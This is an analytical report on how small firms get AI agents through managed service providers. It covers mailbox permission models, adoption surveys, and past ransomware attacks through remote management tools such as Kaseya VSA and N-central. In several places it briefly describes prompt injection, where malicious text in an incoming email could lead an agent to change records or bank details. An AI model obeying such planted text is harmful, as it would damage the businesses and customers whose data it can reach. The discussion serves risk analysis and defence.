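# Small businesses, managed service providers and the safety of AI agents

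## Who stands between the AI developer and the small business

Many small businesses, such as dental clinics and ten-person law offices, buy software through an IT firm rather than from the company that wrote it. The firm installs and maintains their email, backups and accounting program, and helps when something stops working. These firms now also sell AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions in other systems, such as sending email, changing records or running commands. For example, an agent might find an overdue invoice, write a payment reminder and send it, whereas a chatbot would only suggest the wording.

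The IT firm needs administrator access to do its job, and the agent needs access of its own. The small business can't check either of them very well. So it matters whether intermediaries, the firms between the maker of an AI product and the business that uses it, are the weakest point in the safety of AI agents at small firms or those firms' main protection.

### The firms in the chain and their tools

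In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent as a model plus the external tools, data sources, memory and planning routine that let it act. Someone also has to set the agent's goals, the conditions that trigger it and its privileges in other systems. The company that trained the model supplies only the model, and other firms choose the rest.

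A reseller sells another company's product, as when a computer shop sells Microsoft 365 subscriptions to a florist. A distributor is a wholesaler that sells to resellers. In the full chain Microsoft describes for its cloud products, Microsoft sells to the distributor, the distributor to the reseller, and the reseller to the business. Some resellers buy directly from Microsoft, but Microsoft's *Drive profitability as a Cloud Solution Provider* recommends that most go through a distributor. An integrator makes separate products work together, for example by making a web shop's orders appear in its accounting program.

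A managed service provider, or MSP, runs IT for other organizations, called its clients, for a regular fee. It usually has administrator access to their systems. A veterinary clinic might pay an MSP a fixed sum per employee per month to update its laptops, create accounts for new staff and fix the printer. One company can fill several roles. Many of Microsoft's resellers, for example, are also MSPs.

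To manage hundreds of computers from one office, an MSP uses a remote monitoring and management (RMM) tool, which has a console at the MSP and a small program on every client's computers. If a browser maker publishes an urgent fix on a Friday evening, one technician can install it at every client before Monday. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) notes in its *JCDC Remote Monitoring & Management Cyber Defense Plan* (2023) that such software works unattended and can change a computer's security settings, applications and local accounts.

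Much of a small firm's work now sits in a tenant rather than on its own computers. A tenant is one organization's separate account and data within a shared cloud service. Two law firms may both use Microsoft 365, but neither can open the other's mail because Microsoft keeps their tenants separate. Programs can have access to a tenant too. A standing permission is access that someone grants to an application once, and the application can then keep using it without anyone signing in again. A backup service that copies every mailbox at two in the morning works this way.

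### An agent for a twelve-person accounting practice

Suppose an accounting practice has twelve staff and a shared mailbox. All day, customers send it receipts, new addresses and questions about deadlines. The owner wants an agent that reads each message, updates the customer's record and drafts a reply. The practice already uses a managed service provider (MSP) that serves sixty businesses, so the owner asks the MSP for one.

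The MSP finds a suitable agent in a distributor's online marketplace. The software vendor that built it wrote the agent's instructions, the connectors to the mailbox and the records program, and the screen on which staff review drafts. The vendor rents the model from a model developer, sends over the text of each email, and gets back either more text or a request to use one of the connectors. The model comes with the developer's safety training, but the developer has probably never heard of the practice and may have no way to tell whether "update the record" refers to a test file or somebody's tax return.

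The distributor's role is commercial. Microsoft says most distributors offer resellers technical training, marketing help and credit terms. Distributors also help with billing and support. In this example the distributor never touches the mailbox. The MSP does everything else. It is the reseller because it sends the practice the monthly bill, and the integrator because it connects the agent to the records program.

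Next, someone with authority over the practice's tenant has to accept the list of permissions the vendor has drawn up for the agent. This takes about a minute and is probably the most important decision for safety. Microsoft offers two kinds of permission. Under a delegated permission, the agent acts for a signed-in person and can reach only what that person can reach, so if the receptionist signs in, the agent can't read the partners' private mail. Under an application permission, the agent acts as itself, with nobody signed in, and the permission can cover the whole organization. One application permission, *MailboxItem.ReadWrite.All*, lets an app read, write and delete the items in every user's mailbox.

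This vendor wants application permissions because the agent has to work at night and keep working if the receptionist leaves. Only two very senior administrator roles can accept them. At the practice, the only people with such a role are the owner, who has never opened the admin center, and the MSP's technician, who opens it every day. The technician accepts the permissions the vendor proposed, and the practice, which owns the mail, is told only that the agent is live.

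This goes against the government agencies' advice. They list an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions, and they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A mailbox full of tax documents is sensitive. Anyone who knows the address can also send text to the agent, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, such as an email or a support ticket, that the agent treats as an instruction.

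A narrower choice was available. *Outlook Semantic MCP*, documentation from the AI company Unique, describes a mailbox connector that uses delegated permissions and so reaches only the signed-in user's data. (MCP is a protocol for connecting models to tools and is unrelated to MSP.) Even this access continues after the user signs in, because the connector holds a renewable "refresh token". Without it, users would have to sign in again about every hour. Microsoft refuses some high-risk permissions to agent identities, a type of account it provides for agents. That rule does not seem to cover an agent that its vendor registered as an ordinary application.

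The vendor, the MSP and the owner can now each get into the practice's data. The vendor's agent has application permissions, and Microsoft explains that an app with these permissions signs in with its own ID and secret. The vendor keeps that secret on its own servers for every business that has installed the agent. A thief who stole it could use the agent's permissions directly, without having to trick the agent. The MSP has its administrator access, and the owner has a top-level administrator account, whose password is kept in a drawer.

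Each firm also sees a different part of what the agent does. Microsoft's audit log might show that an application opened a message at 9:14, and the records program might show that the same application changed a field at 9:15. Probably only the vendor's log shows what happened in between, though the model developer may keep a copy of the request, depending on its contract with the vendor. The MSP can read what Microsoft and the records program recorded, and so could the practice if anyone there knew where to look. Microsoft also lets partners export a client's audit log, decide how long to keep it, and turn auditing on or off, so the MSP can turn off a log that records its own work.

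Suppose a small business finds that its AI agent has written new bank details into forty customer records, and the staff call their MSP. A technician can cut the agent off within minutes and, if the backup is recent, restore the records. Explaining what happened is harder. The cause could have been a malicious email, a mistake in the vendor's instructions or an odd output from the model, and the agencies warn that fragmented logs make it difficult to tell which component or design choice caused an error. Business of Tech, a news and analysis outlet for MSPs, argues that an MSP becomes the "operator of record" when an agent acts under an identity the MSP configured or governs, and that clients will expect it to prove what ran, under which identity, and how fast it can undo the damage. This is a trade analyst's reading of what clients want, and contracts and courts may divide responsibility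 differently.

### Why the practice hands over its keys

The practice acted reasonably here. The agencies' advice on running agents includes threat modelling, phased deployment, anomaly detection, regular penetration tests and fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged action. They wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and it assumes an organization has security staff. At a firm of twelve, security might take a few hours a week, which is too little work for a dedicated job and too specialized for a bookkeeper to take on. Sixty such firms together can pay for full-time specialists. CISA's *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers*, a joint advisory with British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand authorities, gives much the same reason for using MSPs, which is that organizations can support their systems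 without hiring more staff or building the skills themselves.

MSP services usually need trusted network connections and privileged access to the client's systems, according to the same advisory. An MSP uses this access, for example, to open a former employee's mail to a colleague or to lock a missing laptop at eleven at night. Asking for the owner's approval each time would make the service slower and more expensive, and the owner would always say yes anyway. An MSP with sixty clients also needs to see them together. Microsoft 365 Lighthouse, a portal Microsoft makes for MSPs with small and medium-sized clients, shows users, devices and data from many tenants in one view.

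Microsoft has tried to narrow this access. Partners could once hold the Global Administrator role, the most powerful one, in a client's tenant indefinitely. Microsoft's *Granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP) API overview* describes this as a potential security exposure. Under the newer system, set out in Microsoft's *Introduction to granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP)*, the client grants specific roles for a limited time, and the MSP can control its staff's access separately for each client. An MSP working this way cannot open another user's mailbox from the mail system's admin center, but it can manage mailbox delegation, the setting that determines who may open whose mailbox.

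How much Microsoft's granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP) narrow an MSP's access depends on the person who grants the roles. Microsoft's *Customer approval of partner GDAP request* tells the client to open the link in the MSP's invitation email and select "Approve all". An owner who doesn't know the difference between the Exchange Administrator and Helpdesk Administrator roles has little basis for doing anything else.

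### Three claims and a rival view

"The MSP is the weak link" runs together three claims, and evidence could support one while sinking another.

Small firms cannot judge what they buy. The owner of the accounting practice can see the price, that the technician is friendly and that the printer works, but not whether the MSP protects its administrator accounts properly or read the agent's permission list before accepting it. CISA and its partner agencies advise clients to verify by audit that MSP accounts are used only for appropriate purposes. This is sound advice for clients that have an auditor, but a small firm may not. Evidence that small firms can tell careful MSPs from careless ones would count against this claim. Certification, in which an outside assessor states that a provider meets a written standard, might help them do so.

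Another claim is that intermediaries concentrate access to many firms. According to CISA's 2023 plan, attackers who exploit remote management products can gain footholds in MSPs' servers and, through them, in the networks of thousands of small and medium-sized businesses. The result would be correlated loss, meaning harm to many clients at once because they share a provider or a tool. Access is also concentrated outside the MSP. The agent's vendor holds a secret that works in every tenant where someone accepted its application permissions, and a few remote management companies have a large share of their market. A test of this claim therefore has to identify where in the chain the shared access sits.

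The remaining claim is that neither the market nor the law corrects poor care by MSPs. Clients might leave careless MSPs, courts might make them pay damages, insurers might charge them more and regulators might set minimum standards. If enough of that happens, the other two claims matter much less. Diners can't inspect a restaurant's kitchen either, and one restaurant can make a hundred people ill in an evening, but people eat out without much worry because someone else inspects the kitchen.

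The opposing view is that an MSP is the only security expertise most small firms will ever have. CISA holds a version of this view. In the same plan as its warning, it calls the structure of this market an opportunity to improve security at scale, because a better-defended tool or MSP helps every business downstream. Microsoft lets ordinary users consent to an app's access to their own data unless the organization restricts it, so without an MSP, the practice's receptionist might connect a consumer AI assistant to the mailbox. An MSP can turn that option off for all sixty clients.

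Scott Chasin, chief executive of the distributor Pax8, makes a similar argument in an interview, *Pax8 CEO* (Wood, 2026). Chasin says that consumer bots are already entering small businesses without controls, and that any small business would find it difficult to govern them on its own. Pax8 sells agents and management tools through MSPs, so it profits if they accept this argument. The point about the receptionist is still valid despite that interest. But Chasin also wants tools that let an MSP manage agents across many clients at once, which would concentrate access further.

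Both sides can be right about the facts and still disagree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the sixty firms has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a year on its own. With the MSP's help, the chance of a breach through the firm's own mistakes falls to 2 percent, but there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone breaks into the MSP and reaches all sixty. The firms would average three breaches a year on their own and about 1.8 with the MSP. But with the MSP, all sixty could go down in the same week and need help from the same eight technicians.

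## What surveys and suppliers' documents show about adoption

The accounting practice in the example is invented, so it doesn't show how common such arrangements are. Statistics offices survey businesses about whether they use AI and publish good figures by firm size. But most of their questionnaires don't distinguish an agent that edits customer records from a chatbot that polishes an email, or record whether an MSP supplied either one. Trade associations and security companies survey MSPs, but they usually have something to sell.

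### AI use by size of firm

The US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. Only about one in ten responds. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 117,000 businesses from this survey for the winter of 2025–26. The sample leaves out businesses without employees, such as freelance bookkeepers who work alone.

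Older figures from this survey can mislead because the question has changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a florist who drafted emails with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. It then began asking whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions". The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that about 12 percent of firms with 250 or more employees answered yes in September 2025 and about 30 percent in February 2026. The new wording probably explains most of that increase. In October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to change the question again. It now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI, and the new figures may be hard to compare with earlier ones.

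Between December 2025 and early May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Willison's averages, which run to October, rise for every size of firm, so AI use at the smallest firms may have begun to rise over the summer. Firms with one to four employees also report slightly more AI use than firms with five to nineteen. This may be because, at a firm of two, the person who answers the survey is also the person who uses the chatbot. But the difference is only one or two percentage points, and Willison's chart does not show the sampling error.

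In the European Union, 20 percent of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reported these figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The figures exclude smaller businesses, such as a dental clinic with six staff. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) breaks Eurostat's German data down by size. The OECD (2026), an organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes averages for its members, and Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, publishes its own figures.

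One UK survey, from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), has results for June 2026 that include businesses with fewer than ten employees. The other, *AI Adoption Research* (2026) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is based on 3,500 telephone interviews, held between February and May 2025, with businesses that have at least five employees. It did not sample health care, so it also leaves out businesses like the dental clinic.

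| Figures | Date | AI use at small firms | AI use at large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Willison, from Census data) | to October 2026 | 23.3% (1–4 employees), 21.1% (5–9), 22.1% (10–19) | 40.7% (250 or more) |
| United Kingdom (ONS) | June 2026 | 28% (0–9) | 49% (250 or more) |
| United Kingdom (DSIT) | spring 2025 | 14% (5–9) | 36% |
| OECD countries (OECD) | 2025 | 17.4% | 52.0% |
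| Germany (*Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption*) | 2025 | 23.1% (10–49) | 57.0% (250 or more) |
| Ireland (CSO) | 2025 | 17.2% | 57.7% |

In each of these countries, large firms are more likely than small firms to report using AI, from a little under twice as likely to more than three times as likely. The countries are hard to compare with each other because the dates and definitions differ.

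Adoption figures also depend heavily on who answers the survey. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The ONS quotes a UK figure of 71 percent from that research, twice its own 35 percent for businesses with ten or more employees. It attributes part of the difference to executives taking a broader view of whether their firm uses any AI. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. A firm with that level of use probably counts as using AI, but hardly as having handed work over to it.

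### How many firms use agents

Census Bureau and ONS surveys don't show how many of these businesses use agents. Before October 2026, the Bureau asked for a single yes or no on AI use, giving "virtual agents" as one example alongside machine learning and voice recognition. The ONS asks about types of AI technology, but its published list has no entry for agents. It found that 18 percent of businesses with ten or more employees used large language models, the text models behind chatbots, and 16 percent used tools for creating images and other visual content. An owner whose agent updates customer records would presumably select large language models, as would an owner who once asked a chatbot for a slogan.

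The CSO has a closer category, "automating workflows or assisting in decision making", which 6.2 percent of Irish enterprises reported in 2025. It still combines software that acts with software that only advises, such as a program that ranks job applicants for a manager to read.

DSIT's interviewers went through a list of technologies, including "agentic AI", and asked whether the organization was using each one, even as a pilot. Of the 16 percent of businesses that used any AI, 7 percent said they used agents. That is about 1 percent of all businesses with five or more staff, and the group was only 59 firms.

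Some of the 59 may not have been using agents in the sense this report means. DSIT also held longer interviews with 100 of the businesses surveyed, and very few could explain how agentic AI worked. 13 percent of the agent users said they had used the technology for more than two years, which means they started by early 2023, when hardly anybody sold products under that name. They may have been thinking of older automation, such as rules that sort incoming mail.

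A newer survey gives similar numbers from a more unusual sample. Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026), in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, a paper for the OECD, surveyed small and medium-sized firms that use online platforms. Companies such as Amazon and Rakuten helped them collect 2,018 responses in late 2025 and early 2026. Japan supplied 1,376 of the responses and the United States 23. Most of the results weight each country equally, so one American answer counts about as much as sixty Japanese ones. Bianchini and her colleagues warn against treating the sample as representative, and 61 percent of the firms in it used AI, far above the official rates.

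Among the AI users, 3.6 percent deployed agents, mainly for multi-step work such as managing bookings, invoices or marketing campaigns. That would be around 2 percent of all the firms that responded. But Bianchini and colleagues also give 3.6 percent as the share of AI users that have customized or agentic AI across most of the business, so it isn't quite clear which of the two they measured.

The two surveys suggest that one or two small firms in a hundred knew they were using an agent in 2025 or early 2026. The share has probably grown since, as AI use in general has. The surveys may also miss firms that use an agent without knowing it. If a new version of an accounting program starts chasing late payments by itself, the firm has an agent, but its owner will probably describe it to an interviewer as accounting software.

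### AI at the MSP

A small firm can also have AI working on its systems without using any itself. Suppose someone at a veterinary clinic emails the MSP that the printer has stopped working, and a model at the MSP reads the message, files it and suggests a fix. If the Census Bureau then asks the clinic whether it used AI in the last two weeks, the clinic will truthfully answer no.

MSPs seem to use AI commonly in their own work. BetaNews' *AI reshapes managed security services but it’s a double-edged sword* reports on a survey of MSPs by OpenText Cybersecurity, which sells security products through them. The survey found that 67 percent used AI for customer support, 66 percent for technical support and sorting tickets, and 58 percent for detecting and responding to threats. These uses could matter more for safety than a client's own chatbot, because an MSP's ticket system takes in text from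 every client and its technicians can reach every client's computers. The figures don't show how many of these systems can act on a ticket rather than only sort it.

Only about half of the MSPs in the survey felt prepared to guide small and mid-sized customers in adopting AI tools. The MSPs blamed limited resources, too many separate tools and the difficulty of offering one standard service to clients with different systems. Fewer than half had built or deployed AI security agents for these customers.

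The two readiness figures do not show that MSPs became less ready, although BetaNews describes the change as a sharp decline from 90 percent a year earlier. The 90 percent were MSPs who said they felt ready to meet security needs related to AI, which was a different question. An MSP can be confident that it will catch phishing emails written by a model without knowing which agent to recommend to a florist.

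The article doesn't give the number of MSPs in the sample or the survey's exact wording, and the survey seems to date from 2025. OpenText can also use the result to promote its products. One of its vice presidents comments that MSPs need partners who simplify their operations, then names OpenText's own platform. But the MSPs were rating themselves, and few businesses like to call themselves unprepared, so if anything I would expect half to be an overestimate of the share that are prepared.

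The trade association GTIA, whose members are IT providers, vendors and distributors, reports an even wider gap. In its *State of the Channel 2026* research, 97 percent of organizations said they had adopted AI, and 20 percent said they had the structures to manage it (Tarre, 2026, *GTIA report warns of AI adoption gap in IT channel*). In the IT trade, "channel" means the intermediaries between a technology company and its customers.

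The 20 percent figure covers firms that have governance frameworks, formal policies, adoption processes and commercial strategies good enough to turn AI into long-term business value, so it is not a measure of safety. An MSP with strict rules on what its agents may access could fall into the other 80 percent because it doesn't know how to charge for them, while one with weak rules might rate itself among the 20 percent because it has a good pricing plan. Tarre gives no sample size for this survey either.

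For GTIA's follow-up report of July 2026, which looks for reasons behind the earlier findings, the consulting firm AchieveUnite interviewed IT providers, vendors, distributors, advisers, investors and customers in the first quarter of 2026. It found that many companies had started using AI before they set rules for it. Interviews are a good way to learn how this happens, but they can't show how common it is. GTIA also has an interest in this finding, because it offers its members self-assessment tools and is planning a standard for providers.

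Many MSPs expect to sell more security services based on agents or other AI. In GTIA's research on cybersecurity, 42 percent of respondents in the UK and Ireland expected these services to be among their strongest sources of revenue growth over the next year, as Horton (2026) reports in *AI is rewriting the rules for MSPs in cybersecurity*. This sales forecast doesn't show how many clients have such a service now.

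WatchGuard, a security company that sells through MSPs, surveyed buyers. Its press release, *SMBs Hit a Cybersecurity Breaking Point as 91% Fear AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that 48 percent of organizations rely on MSPs to supplement their own teams and that 54 percent cannot monitor and respond to threats around the clock. The release describes the respondents as nearly 1,000 IT and cybersecurity leaders, but its methodology note lists 842 professionals, surveyed in April 2026, at organizations with 2 to 2,499 employees in 20 countries.

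The survey covered only organizations that employ an IT or cybersecurity professional, which rules out most firms like the accounting practice. It is therefore weak evidence about businesses without such staff, and the release has no figures on agents. The release also presents the results as a "massive opportunity" for MSPs, who are WatchGuard's customers. The point about night-time monitoring is plausible even without the survey, because a team of two would struggle to cover every night as well as the working day.

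In the company description at the end of the release, WatchGuard says that more than 25,000 MSPs use its products to protect over 1.5 million customers, an average of about sixty each. The average could combine a few very large MSPs with many one-person shops. Still, it may be the most useful number in the release, because it gives some idea of how many businesses are affected by how careful one MSP is.

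### Permissions and approval in suppliers' documents

For learning what an agent can do once someone has connected it, technical documentation is better evidence than a survey. There is no common default to report, because each vendor sets its own permissions. Two agents might both be sold to answer customers' emails, but one might have access to a single person's mail and the other to every mailbox in the tenant. An MSP would have to check the permission list to know which access an agent has.

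Suppliers can truthfully advertise two different things as human approval. One is an administrator's approval of the agent's permissions, which happens only once, when the agent is connected. The other is a check on each action, such as the screen on which the practice's staff review drafts. This check is a feature of the vendor's product, and the permissions allow the agent to act without it. If the receptionist gets tired of clicking "send" two hundred times a week and turns on a setting that sends replies automatically, the permissions stay the same. Microsoft then has no new request to show anyone, and the MSP may never hear about the change.

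Managing agents for many clients from one console can also mean two things. An MSP might run sixty separate agents, each with access to one tenant, and monitor them all on one screen, or it might run a single agent with access to all sixty tenants. A malicious email that fools the florist's agent can do damage only at the florist's if the agents are separate, but might also reach the law firm's files if the agent is shared. Scott Chasin of Pax8 calls for tools that manage agents across clients, which could describe either design. A buyer would need to ask whose credentials the agent uses at each client, and whether one instruction can affect more than one client.

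The vendor also decides whether clients can read its own log. That log might show, for example, which email led the agent to change a bank account number.

### Agents that staff connect themselves

Employees can use AI without going through the MSP. Surveys of workers find much more AI use than surveys of firms, and some of the difference is probably use that the firm never approved. In Britain, 55 percent of employees told the ONS that they used AI for work or education, compared with 35 percent of businesses with ten or more employees. In the United States, about 55 percent of workers had used AI for at least one of eleven work tasks, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026).

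Comparing a share of workers with a share of firms can mislead, because large firms use AI more and employ more people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* allows a fairer comparison. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23 percent of US firms, and those firms employed 41 percent of the workforce covered. Even if everyone at those firms used AI, the share of workers using it would be 41 percent, 14 points short of the 55 percent. Timing explains some of the gap, since the firms answered between November 2025 and January 2026 and AI use has grown. The survey of firms also leaves out government and farms. The rest would be people who use AI at firms that don't report it. Bonney and colleagues find that workers sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it.

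Most of this use does not involve agents. Route Fifty lists searching for information (37 percent of workers), writing (32 percent), generating ideas (32 percent) and summarizing or translating (31 percent). An employee who pastes a customer's tax return into a chatbot has disclosed it to another company, but the chatbot cannot access the practice's records. The danger changes when the employee clicks "connect" and gives the assistant access to the mailbox. None of these surveys counts such connections. DSIT states that its survey cannot show unapproved use, because the interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for technology.

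Small firms may have less hidden AI use than large ones because their owners work closely with staff. The ONS found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how many of their employees used AI. But an owner who knows that staff use a tool may still not have checked it. One very small business told DSIT that its decisions about AI were "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary" because of its size. DSIT also found that, among firms using AI, an average of 38 percent of staff used it at those with five to nine employees, compared with 20 percent at large ones.

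Owners can bypass the MSP too. The ONS found that businesses in retail, manufacturing and hospitality most often got their AI as free-to-use software, which needs no supplier. In payment data from JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, 6.5 percent of small firms that started in 2025 paid for an AI tool in their first month, up from 1.6 percent of those that started in 2023. A business that young has probably not hired an MSP yet. Payment data can also miss agents bought through an MSP, since an agent billed as one line on an MSP's monthly bill would probably not show up as a payment for AI.

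Of these sources, only DSIT asked firms how they got their agents. Of the 59 firms that used agents, 65 percent had bought external or ready-made software, 12 percent had developed the agent in-house, 10 percent had outsourced the development and 13 percent didn't know. An agent from an MSP's marketplace and one the owner bought with a credit card would both count as bought, so the answers don't show what share came from MSPs.

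Few small firms without an MSP seem likely to notice a connection that an employee has made. In the survey by Bianchini and colleagues, 46 percent of firms had minimal or no security measures, 13 percent regularly reviewed their staff's access to systems, and 7 percent had an outside expert assess their security at least once a year. Only 34 percent reported a firewall or a virtual private network, though Bianchini and colleagues suspect that others rely on one without knowing it. An owner whose MSP handles security in the background might well answer no to every question.

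### How firms configure their agents

DSIT asked AI users how much people check what the AI produces. Two thirds reported significant input or checking, and only 2 percent reported none. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that only 2 percent of small and mid-sized companies in a European Commission survey fully automated decisions. Both results are reassuring about AI in general, but neither shows whether anyone checks an agent before it changes a record outside working hours. In DSIT's survey, 85 percent of AI users had text tools, and someone who asks a chatbot for a letter normally reads it before sending it. The European survey was about AI and other software that helps managers with tasks, schedules and staffing.

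Suppliers' documentation can't show how agents are set up and used in practice either. It sets out which permissions a vendor may request and which an administrator may refuse, but not which ones a busy technician accepted. It also doesn't show whether the client still uses the review screen after three months, or whether anyone has ever opened the log. A managed service provider that turns off user consent for all its clients can sell the same agent, with the same documentation, as one that has never looked at the setting.

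Vendors and MSPs hold much of this information. The vendor of the practice's agent could count how many of its customers accepted application permissions and how many turned off the review of drafts. An MSP could list every application with access to its sixty tenants. Comparing such lists from a random sample of MSPs with what each client believed it had agreed to would reveal more about the safety of agents at small firms than any of these surveys can.

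## Attacks through remote management tools

Remote management tools gave MSPs broad access to their clients' systems long before AI agents arrived, and attackers have repeatedly abused that access. The break-ins below show what can happen when someone steals access to many businesses, although none of the attackers got in through a client's AI agent.

In most of these attacks, the attackers gain control of an MSP's console or a technician's computer. They can then do anything the technician could do, such as run a command or install a program on a client's computers. A veterinary clinic's laptop accepts the attackers' program as it would a browser update, because both arrive through the MSP's management tool, and nobody at the clinic has to click on anything.

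### Early cases

The first well-known case was an espionage campaign. From about 2014, hackers whom US prosecutors later linked to China's Ministry of State Security broke into large MSPs and used their access to steal clients' trade secrets. PwC and BAE Systems, which investigated the campaign, named it Cloud Hopper in 2017. The hackers mostly targeted big companies, so the risk to a small business such as a dental clinic was low.

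Criminals later used the same kind of access to spread ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. In August 2019 they encrypted computers at 22 local governments in Texas on a single morning, through the remote tool of an MSP they all used. The mayor of Keene, one of the towns, said the attackers wanted $2.5 million. The state said it knew of nobody who had paid.

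In 2024 attackers targeted ScreenConnect, a tool that many MSPs used to see and control distant computers. ConnectWise, the US company that makes it, learned of two flaws in the tool on February 13 and disclosed them on February 19, according to Unit 42 (2024), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Two days later Unit 42 found ScreenConnect running at 18,188 internet addresses.

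According to SC Media, Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet for insecure systems, counted more than 8,200 vulnerable ScreenConnect installations on February 21 and about 3,800, nearly half as many, on February 29, ten days after the announcement. Some of this delay is reasonable, because organizations like to test an update before they install it everywhere. But researchers at At-Bay, a cyber insurer, told SC Media that ransomware groups can start using a newly disclosed flaw within hours.

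On March 1, the British security company Sophos (2024) was still adding new attacks to its account. Noel Bradford's *ConnectWise ScreenConnect*, a blog post fiercely critical of ConnectWise, reports that Sophos found the same ransomware on more than 30 customer networks. ConnectWise was responsible for the flaws, but after February 19 an MSP running its own server could protect its clients by updating it.

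In 2025 attackers broke into one MSP's copy of SimpleHelp, another remote management tool. They stole data and sent ransomware to multiple computers, according to a report on Sophos's investigation in the trade publication MSP Success (2025). Sophos had moderate confidence that the attackers used flaws SimpleHelp had disclosed that January, months before the attack. If so, the MSP could have prevented the attack by installing the fix.

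### Kaseya in 2021

The best-known case began on Friday, July 2, 2021, just before the US Independence Day weekend. A criminal group called REvil attacked servers running VSA, a remote management tool made by Kaseya. The group used a flaw in VSA to get in without a valid password, then used VSA to send out ransomware disguised as a software update.

REvil broke into 60 of Kaseya's direct customers and through them reached about 1,500 businesses, according to The Record's *China-linked hackers turning popular cybersecurity tool into ransomware launchpad, Microsoft warns*. That is an average of 25 businesses per direct customer. The Swedish grocery chain Coop closed most of its roughly 800 shops because a company that supported its checkouts used Kaseya's VSA software.

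Progressive Computing, an MSP in Yonkers, New York, fared much worse than average. Burke (2026), in *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact In ConnectWise Cloud Backup*, reports that the ransomware hit all 80 of its clients, an example of correlated loss. Restoring most of their computers took 17 days, even with volunteers from other MSPs, who were free to help because REvil had hit dozens of MSPs rather than thousands.

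Most of the blame belongs to Kaseya. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group of volunteer researchers, had privately reported the flaw to the company in April, and Kaseya was still working on a fix in July. MSPs had no fix to install, although they could have kept their VSA servers off the open internet. Clients could do almost nothing except keep backups that VSA could not reach.

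Kaseya limited the damage by acting quickly once the attack began. REvil had attacked only servers that customers ran themselves. Kaseya switched off the servers it hosted and told customers to switch off theirs, and most stayed off until it released a fix on July 11. As a result, even MSPs that REvil had not attacked spent nine days without the tool they used to look after their clients. About three weeks after the attack, Kaseya obtained a key that unlocked the victims' files. By then, most of the computers at Progressive's clients were working again.

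### N-central in 2026

Five years later, attackers found a similar way into N-central, a remote management tool that thousands of MSPs use. Its maker, N-able, began investigating on July 31, 2026. The flaw let attackers take full control of an N-central server without a password and then open remote sessions on the computers it managed.

N-able's *N-central Security Update* (2026) of August 1 described a flaw in older versions and recommended upgrading to version 2026.3, but that version was vulnerable too, so MSPs that upgraded were still exposed. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-18577* (2026) explains that N-able had fixed an earlier flaw incompletely and attackers had found a way around the fix. N-able released an emergency fix on August 2 and, after discovering a related way in, another on August 6.

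Ransomware may have followed within a day or two of the first break-ins. Microsoft reported that Storm-1175, a criminal group it links to China, began using a new kind of ransomware on August 2. According to The Record, Microsoft considers the N-central flaw the likely way in but has not confirmed this. In earlier attacks, the group sometimes went from first access to encrypting everything in under 24 hours.

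Huntress' *Rapid Response* (2026) has the best figures on how quickly N-central's users reacted. Huntress, a US security company that monitors computers for MSPs and their clients, checked which of its partners' and customers' N-central servers had the fix. Shortly after midnight on August 3, about a day after the fix came out, 55.6 percent of the cloud servers it could reach were still unpatched. By early afternoon nearly all of them had the fix, but 28.6 percent of the servers that organizations ran themselves did not.

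Rescana, another security company, dates the first of these figures to "several days" after the fix, which makes the response look slower than it was. N-able upgrades the servers it hosts, so it was probably responsible for much of the overnight delay. MSPs had to upgrade self-hosted servers themselves. Huntress gives only percentages, so the number of businesses managed through an unpatched server is unknown.

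The attackers had set up hidden connections on clients' computers, and upgrading N-central does not remove them (The Hacker News, 2026). N-able's *N-central Security Update* (August 10, 2026) advised anyone who had waited more than a few days to install the fix to assume that attackers might already be inside, even if the company's scanning tool found nothing. For an MSP with sixty clients, that means checking user accounts and activity at every one of them.

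By September, an MSP could have installed every available fix for N-central and still been vulnerable. On September 4, Huntress began investigating a break-in at a customer whose N-central server was fully patched. Huntress found new flaws, and N-able released two more emergency fixes in two days. Huntress could not determine which flaw the attackers had used because the server no longer had logs from the time of the break-in.

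N-able's incident page confirmed that attackers had exploited the last of these flaws, but its release notes reported no confirmed case. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on September 8, and the next day the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore urged users to patch immediately in its alert *Active Exploitation of Vulnerability in N-Able N-Central* (2026).

MSPs had one precaution that did not depend on N-able. In August, Huntress advised them to let only known locations connect to the console, so that strangers could not reach it. Yet in September, Shadowserver found nearly 1,500 N-central servers exposed to the internet, according to ThaiCERT's *N-able Releases Hotfix for Severe RCE Vulnerability in N-central*.

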